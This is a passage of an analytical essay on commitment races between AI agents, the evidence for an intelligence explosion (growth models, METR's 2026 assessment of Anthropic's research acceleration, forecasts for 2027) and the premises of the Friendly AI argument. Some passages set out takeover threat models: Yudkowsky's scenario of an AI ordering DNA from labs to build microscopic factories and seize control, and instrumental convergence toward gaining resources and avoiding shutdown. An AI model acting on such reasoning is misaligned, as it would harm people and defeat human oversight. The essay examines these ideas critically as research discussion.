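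Even agents that aren't aggressive can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless himself when he first heard of the idea, but was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

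One of his readers objected that a commitment is useless if the opponent never learns of it. In a game of chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold so that her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Similarly, an agent can decline to simulate its opponent, which helps if the opponent expects it to do so. But if both drivers commit because each mistakenly thinks the other is watching, they still crash.

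### Whether a good policy would foresee the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which two people divide $10 and get nothing if they can't agree. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than an even split, no matter who committed first.

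A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested a similar policy for Chicken, which is to go straight often enough that a bully would regret not having coordinated. With the payoffs above, if a driver goes straight with probability *x* against a committed opponent, that opponent averages 1 − 11*x*. When *x* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the bully does worse by committing than if both had swerved. But at that threshold the driver averages about −1.8 against an opponent who has committed anyway, compared with −1 if she always swerved. The policy is worthwhile if it deters enough bullies.

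Soto accepts that a superintelligent agent could adopt a policy like this. He doubts that most would, because the right policy depends on what an agent expects of others before it meets them. An agent might expect its opponents to simulate it and yield, and so commit to being stubborn. Or it might think that $6 is its fair share and punish anyone who holds out for an even split. It could defend this policy as Yudkowsky defends his, by arguing that it gives others the right incentives. Two agents with different ideas of fairness would then punish each other.

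Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently intelligent agents won't reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated than they are. Soto replies that intelligence may not help much here, because the problem gets harder as the agents get more intelligent. A more powerful agent will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Likewise, more capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also to get a little more than their share. This is a good reason not to assume that agents will coordinate, though it doesn't show that conflict will prevail.

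Dai is also less confident than Yudkowsky. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn the answer in the Ultimatum game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there is a basic problem he can't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have. So a good updateless policy would plausibly foresee the race, but nobody has specified that policy.

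A partial remedy is to make conflict less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of some resource before seeing the other's demand. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies. For instance, the drivers could pad their cars so that each loses 2 instead of 10 in a crash, but agree to drive as though they would still lose 10. The agreement is essential because if they took the padding into account, committing would look attractive whenever *s* was above one half, and they would crash more often. Even with padding, the drivers still have to work out who should swerve.

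### Starting high and lowering demands

Vanessa Kosoy has sketched infra-Bayesian haggling, a way for agents to reach agreement by learning. Each agent starts with the most optimistic hypothesis about what it can get from the others. It acts on this until events prove it false, then moves to a less optimistic one.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which another researcher wrote under Kosoy's guidance, applies this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players start by defecting, each expecting the other to tolerate it. When this fails, they try hypotheses that require them to cooperate some of the time. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they should end up cooperating on most rounds. If one lowers its demands somewhat faster, the other may get away with defecting occasionally. If one lowers them much faster, it may settle for what it can guarantee by always defecting, and then both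 will probably defect.

Kosoy first told Dai that these agents would converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. While working out the details for him, she realised that some of her earlier claims were wrong and corrected them. She still expects every agent to get at least what it could guarantee on its own. With two players, she expects an efficient outcome if both take about the same time to lower their demands from the highest to that guaranteed minimum. With three or more, the outcome can be inefficient even if the game is symmetric and the agents are identical apart from their random choices.

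Kosoy expects identical agents to cooperate in Dai's three-player puzzle. If two agents lower their demands at a similar rate and the third is much slower, the two may cooperate while the third defects. If all three move at very different rates, they may all defect. Kosoy therefore thinks a CDT agent could become one that lowers its demands slowly and do no worse than before. But if agents can choose how slowly to lower their demands, being slow is like going straight in Chicken, and the agents are in a race again, this time over the choice of learning method.

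The sketch also assumes that agents can test a hypothesis without ruining their chances under the others. This assumption fails against an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever, and in any game of Chicken where the first crash is fatal. Kosoy hopes to extend the idea to single encounters between agents that can read each other's code. In a later review, she wrote that the argument was informal and that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

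Kosoy argues that no theory could do best against every opponent. In the game of Chicken, any sensible agent will swerve to avoid a rock with "straight" painted on it, so the rock gets the best outcome. When two followers of an ideal theory play each other, the game's symmetry means they should do equally well, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Each then does worse on average than the rock would have done in its place.

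To settle the question in UDT's favour, one would have to prove that a broad class of updateless learners reaches efficient outcomes without assuming that they share code, priors or a standard of fairness. The proof would have to cover one-off encounters and games with more than two players. To answer Dai's puzzle, it would also have to identify the populations in which no learner would gain by replacing itself beforehand with a CDT agent or a rock. A proof that reasonable priors can always lead such learners to crash would instead support Soto. Updateless agents could then be assured of good results only among agents whose priors happened to be compatible.

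## The case for an intelligence explosion

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on how much better AI becomes with more research and on what happens when AI does that research, not on any theory of how an AI should choose. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, one that could outdo every human at designing machines. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had required only that the machine be good enough to design a better one.

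Good also answered an objection that B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no reason for the figure of two, and much of the later debate is about what figure should replace it.

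### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, each with the proviso that no "defeater" intervenes:

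1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three are true, AI++ will arrive before too long unless a defeater intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" can mean centuries, and "soon after" can mean decades.

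For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because some methods don't extend beyond the human level. For example, improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent, and a more accurate emulation of a brain is still an emulation of that brain. Machine learning does extend, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

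The third premise contains Good's argument. Each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, which can design one more intelligent still. The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

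Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing of importance. This is some evidence that small differences in ability can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the next small difference would matter as much.

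Whether the thesis holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if it is true on one measure, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore offers a version that replaces intelligence with any ability that lets a system create systems with more of it, such as programming skill. If that ability is linked to others that people care about, all of them will explode unless something intervenes. He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, in which he includes deliberate prevention.

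### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. The outcome depends on how large this return is and how soon the AI can reinvest it.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, emitted when the products of earlier fissions decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had been enough on their own to produce 1.0006 new neutrons for each one, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

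Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI in these terms. If the return is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the result is a "fizzle". If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Robin Hanson expected roughly this, with world output taking between a month and a year to double. If the return is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, there is an explosion.

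Yudkowsky expects an explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. Evolution doesn't seem to have met steeply diminishing returns in producing intelligence. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection applied a fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas an AI that improved itself would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent, so its progress should accelerate.

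Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would take three years. He doesn't believe these figures, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He uses the example to explain why he distrusts Hanson's preference for extrapolating measured trends. Those trends all come from a period when researchers had essentially the same brains, so they may not continue once the researchers themselves improve.

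This is a good reason not to assume that old trends will hold, but it doesn't establish what trend would replace them. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He wrote that an AI might take "months or years, or days or seconds" to go from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, a range so wide that the evolutionary record can't have narrowed it much. That record also stops at the human level. He argues that there is no known reason for progress to become much harder just above that level.

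### When a feedback loop accelerates

Current work starts from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research a given stock of computers can do when running it. Let *S* be the effort that goes into improving the software. Then

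growth rate of *A* = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

While humans do the research, *S* depends on how many of them there are. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *S* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

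| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | The same | 1.41 times |
| Time for five doublings | 2.8 years | 5 years | 11.2 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 74.8 years |

When λ − β is 0.5, the equation predicts an infinite number of doublings in 3.4 years, so it must stop holding before then. In reality, growth would slow as the software approached some physical limit.

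Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = λ/β. If research effort doubles, *A* can double *r* times before the added difficulty cancels the extra effort. Growth speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

All three columns of the table include a loop from better AI to better research, but the loop accelerates in only one. Good's argument establishes the loop but assumes that it accelerates. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the human population as a historical example of a loop that accelerated. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years, from 1960 to 2000, to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways to farm it.

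For software, the estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves play. These data give an *r* of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single average rate of progress. None of the five results is statistically distinguishable from 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds estimates for language models, but its range also includes 1, and its measures of research effort and progress are poor too.

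Research takes computing power as well as thought, because researchers have to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by giving thought only a share α of the weight in research, which changes *r* to λα/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, an α of 0.6 lowers *r* from 2 to 1.2. They also raise their estimate of *r* because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. Their median estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

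### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and, with the help of robots, build more chips. They expect AI to take over these tasks in that order. Their estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

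| Loop | Estimate of *r* | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance with the loops above it | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 | 50% | 50% | Training a new model (about three months) |
| Chip technology | About 4, or somewhat less | 65% | 75% | Refitting factories and making the new chips (many months) |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% | Building factories (years) |

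The figure for chip technology comes from several rough adjustments. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues reduce this to three because they assume that human thought makes up only 60 per cent of the inputs. They double it to six because more computing power also allows more capable AI to be trained, then lower it to four because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Finally, they reduce it by an unspecified amount in deference to experts who think that current chip technology is near its limits.

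The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes *r* equal to 1. Any improvement in the robots raises *r* further. Scarce raw materials would lower it, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The values of *r* for different loops add up. A software loop with an *r* of 0.7 would slow down by itself, but together with a chip loop whose *r* is 0.6 it would accelerate. This makes the general thesis considerably more secure than the version in which an AI improves only by rewriting its own code. It also makes a sudden explosion less certain, because the loops most likely to accelerate have the longest delays. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI progress starts no faster than it was in the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast only after AI and robots have taken over building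 chip factories.

### How fast, and who gets ahead

Whether the explosion would be over in months depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and how far it can go, as well as on whether it accelerates. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, all thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of computers stays the same. They guess that software progress would at first be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In their simulations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

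Most of the three-year result doesn't depend on further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of overall AI progress. Davidson and colleagues would count a jump like this as an intelligence explosion even if progress didn't speed up again afterwards.

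Fitting ten years of progress into one usually requires acceleration to continue for a long time, so the limits on software efficiency need to be far away. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching them. If recent trends held, that would equal about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But they think AI is very unlikely to go from the human level to superintelligence in days, as Yudkowsky thought possible, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months.

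The claim that one project would gain a decisive lead is a separate one, and the growth equation gives it some support. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart, share nothing, and each take a year to double their software's efficiency for the first time. If λ − β is 0.5, the leader's software is 16 per cent more efficient than the follower's when the follower starts, and 11 times as efficient by the time the leader's efficiency has doubled ten times. If λ − β is −0.5, the lead shrinks from 22 per cent to less than 1 per cent over the same ten doublings. Acceleration therefore widens a lead only until the leader gets close to the limits. After that, the follower catches up within months, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop it.

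Who could do this depends on which loop drives the explosion. Davidson and colleagues think that a large software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, where most of the computing power is. An explosion that needed new factories would involve mines, power stations and chip-makers in many countries, which would spread power more widely.

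In Yudkowsky's scenario, the leader acts before anyone can catch up. His AI works out how to predict protein shapes, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules within days, and uses them to build microscopic factories. The estimates of *r* measure how quickly AI gets better at improving AI, not whether this scenario is possible. Chalmers regards it as an open question how closely that ability is tied to others, such as solving scientific problems or waging war. He suspects that enough of them are connected for an explosion to matter. But for one project to gain control of the world, the connection would have to be close enough to turn a lead of a few months in AI research into a lasting advantage over everyone else.

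## Objections to the intelligence explosion and the evidence so far

Robin Hanson doubted that any one project could turn a lead in AI into control over everyone else. When he debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in 2008, he accepted that machines as capable as people might make the world economy grow many times faster, but not that this growth would happen inside one team's computers while the rest of the world carried on as before.

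### One project or a whole economy

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It wants an investor to fund this improvement in private until it can outcompete every other firm. Hanson thought the investor should be sceptical, because tools have always helped people make better tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history had substantially raised the growth rate of the world economy. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team invented the mouse but didn't take over the computer industry.

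Hanson was doubtful because he thought that a capable mind, like a rich economy, depends on a huge number of small, separate improvements, so a group working alone would fall behind groups that traded them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains, whereas an AI would be improving the mind that makes the improvements.

The AI that companies have since built doesn't closely match what either Yudkowsky or Hanson described. Developers train general learning systems instead of entering knowledge piece by piece, which would have surprised Yudkowsky less than Hanson. But training takes enormous amounts of human writing, chips from other companies and a large staff, so the work is much closer to the economy Hanson described than to a program rewriting itself in a basement. Hanson's objection also leaves open whether progress will accelerate, since it could speed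 up across a whole industry without any one firm pulling far ahead of the rest.

### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would improve faster and faster until it was far more intelligent than people.

He first argues that the claim that growth will accelerate for a long time is extraordinary, so its supporters need extraordinary evidence. This is reasonable, and Good and Chalmers offered no evidence that strong. But this only sets a cautious person's starting point, and it matters less as people measure AI research directly.

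Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites, among other evidence, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This decline in research productivity is compatible with acceleration. An eighteenfold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. That makes the *r* of the growth model about 5, well above the 1 that acceleration requires. Thorstad is right that returns diminish, but for chips they diminished too slowly to support his conclusion. The objection is still serious for software, where estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

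He also expects bottlenecks, since speeding up most of a process doesn't help much if one slow part remains. The most important possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and factories and power stations are expensive. Nobody disputes these limits, but an explosion needs only plenty of room to grow before it reaches them. Davidson and colleagues guessed that software could become a trillion times more efficient before reaching its limit. If the true figure were a hundred, Thorstad would be right even with *r* well above 1.

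Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had made the same point about measures of intelligence. This doesn't vindicate Chalmers, because Thorstad can answer that anyone can produce an explosion by choosing the right scale. The feedback loop depends on how much research a given stock of computers can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

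### Thinking without experiments

An AI company could have a million brilliant ideas and too few computers to test them. How much this would slow it down depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra computing power. Economists often represent this with the formula

*S* = (α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *S* is total research effort, *L* is labour (human or AI), *K* is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how well one input can stand in for the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the simpler one that Davidson and Houlden used. The results below assume that α is one half and that computing power stays fixed.

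| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is below 1, better software eventually stops increasing research effort, and the software loop slows down regardless of the initial value of *r*.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. Their estimate was well above 1 when they measured *K* by the computing power available for research, but close to zero when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run near the size of the largest current models. The results differ because the largest models grew so fast that a company could have far more computing power without being able to run many more experiments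 at that scale.

Neither result settles the matter, because the data cover only four companies over ten years. The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, and only some discoveries carry over to larger ones. Optimists add that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments.

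### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because invention is only the first step. Companies must then build products on a new method, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will learn many practical skills only through use in the real world, at whatever speed people are prepared to allow.

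An AI company needs nobody else's permission to use AI in its own research, so the software loop could largely avoid these delays. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI companies can adopt it very quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, the company's model, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against the loop in which robots build chip factories, and against the assumption that better AI research quickly brings power over everything else.

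### Do programmers really work faster?

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known controlled trial of AI's effect on programming speed. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

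That result was soon out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that developers from the original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 per cent less. These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers kept out of the trial certain tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI.

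METR's earlier finding that people are poor judges of AI's usefulness has held up better. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey on AI's usefulness, partly because of this finding and partly because the sample was small.

Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic also regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Speeding up training code is real research work, but it has a clear score, which other parts of research lack.

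In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a clearer measure of how much AI speeds up labour. He suggested that a fourfold speed-up should mean a company would be equally happy with AI or with staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

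### Inside Anthropic

The estimates rose quickly after that. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that its research had sped up by less than double, but it was less confident than before because models were reaching the top scores on its tests. METR then spent 11 weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent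 of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered in late 2025.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead, which would count against Hanson, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers". If that fear is justified, some useful advances leak out more slowly than Hanson's argument requires.

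A sudden rise can also come from a new method. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best, so the data looked more like one change of pace than continuous acceleration.

METR's estimate of a doubling nevertheless implies a much larger increase in the effectiveness of research labour, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Growth in training compute supplies part of AI progress, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If thought and experiments matter equally in software research, and σ is 1, labour must then have become four to nine times as effective.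 The figure is higher still because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold gain, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

Under the first column of the table above, no amount of labour could have done this, because adding labour while computers stay fixed can at most double effort. If METR is right about AI's share, the case for a severe compute bottleneck looks considerably weaker than it did in 2025.

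But the amount of computing power may not have stayed fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but growth in the compute used for experiments might. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is effective labour and *K* is research compute. If labour becomes four times as effective and the company quadruples its research compute to match, progress is four times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

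The software loop has to accelerate on the computers a company already has, so the reply that AI still caused the purchase doesn't help much there. METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. The compute objection has weakened but still stands.

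### What the mathematics adds

It is no longer reasonable to object that AI is incapable of original thought at the highest level. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in the few months before December 2026. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. The two rival firms reached this level within weeks of each other, as Hanson would have expected.

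These results also weaken the claim that a field's remaining problems must be too hard for a machine that learned from human work. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI research will accelerate, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and failed attempts are cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved those 372 problems out of about 4,000, and that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000. A 9 per cent success rate is excellent at that price, but it would be far too expensive if every failure were a large training run.

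The theorems also don't improve the AI systems that found them, and an intelligence explosion requires discoveries that do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects such ideas to become useful in time. If anything, AI's ability to produce many proofs with little effort strengthens the compute objection, because as reasoning takes fewer resources, experiments make up a larger share of what research requires.

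### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, is among those most impressed by METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

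Their starting point is that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is roughly what METR's figures imply, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. They then extrapolate in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
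| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match 1.7 today | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence and nearly all of it comes from one company. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace human programmers to mid-2028, from late 2029 three months earlier. The August update barely changed the group's dates. At that point, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. A surprise of that size is a good reason to revise the model, as Lifland and colleagues are doing, and not to trust its next output too far.

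The first three methods don't assume that automation will make progress faster than it is now. AI could therefore replace human researchers in 2027 even if *r* is below 1. The value of *r* matters for what happens after that.

### Finding out whether *r* is above 1

We can't infer *r* from a rise in speed while AI is taking over more of the work. Suppose software used to double in efficiency every year, AI takes over the research and initially works at eight times that pace, and λ − β is −0.5, so that *r* is below 1. The first doubling takes six weeks and the next about nine. Each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the last, until the seventh takes a year again. The first six doublings still fit into 25 months, so progress would speed up greatly during the changeover even with *r* below 1.

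Timing successive doublings after AI is doing nearly all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, would decide the question. If the doublings kept getting shorter, *r* would be above 1, and if they kept getting longer, it would be below 1. One or two doublings wouldn't be enough, because chance could easily hide the difference at first. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last when *r* is 1.2, and about 11 per cent more when *r* is 0.8. By the sixth doubling, the time would be 71 per cent of the first in one case and 168 per cent in the other.

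Researchers would need a measure of efficiency that worked at that point, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Tests that models have already mastered would not work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

No company is likely to stop buying computers just to run the experiment, so in practice researchers would have to correct for the new ones, which requires knowing σ. A company could estimate σ sooner by randomly assigning different computing budgets to similar research teams and comparing what they discover. Anthropic let METR see its training compute in each area of research and the scores of its unreleased models. Anthropic could probably make a rough first estimate of *r* from its own records, but outsiders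 can't from the version it allowed METR to publish.

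## The case that AI must be made friendly by design

The more capable an AI becomes, the more its goals matter, whether or not its progress is accelerating. In 2001 Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however powerful it gets. He excluded designs that are safe only because the AI is too weak or too badly informed to do damage. He and others have argued since then that such an AI won't come about by default, and their case comes down to five premises:

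1. People will build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. An AI can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most final goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. This is instrumental convergence.
4. Human values are complex, and leaving out one of them can ruin the result.
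5. People may be unable to correct a powerful AI whose goals are slightly wrong.

Together, the premises suggest that an AI with badly chosen goals could take what people need to survive. They don't show how likely this is, because the second premise covers only which goals are possible. Judging the likelihood also requires an account of how an AI would come to have one goal rather than another, and Yudkowsky's account has changed a great deal since 2001.

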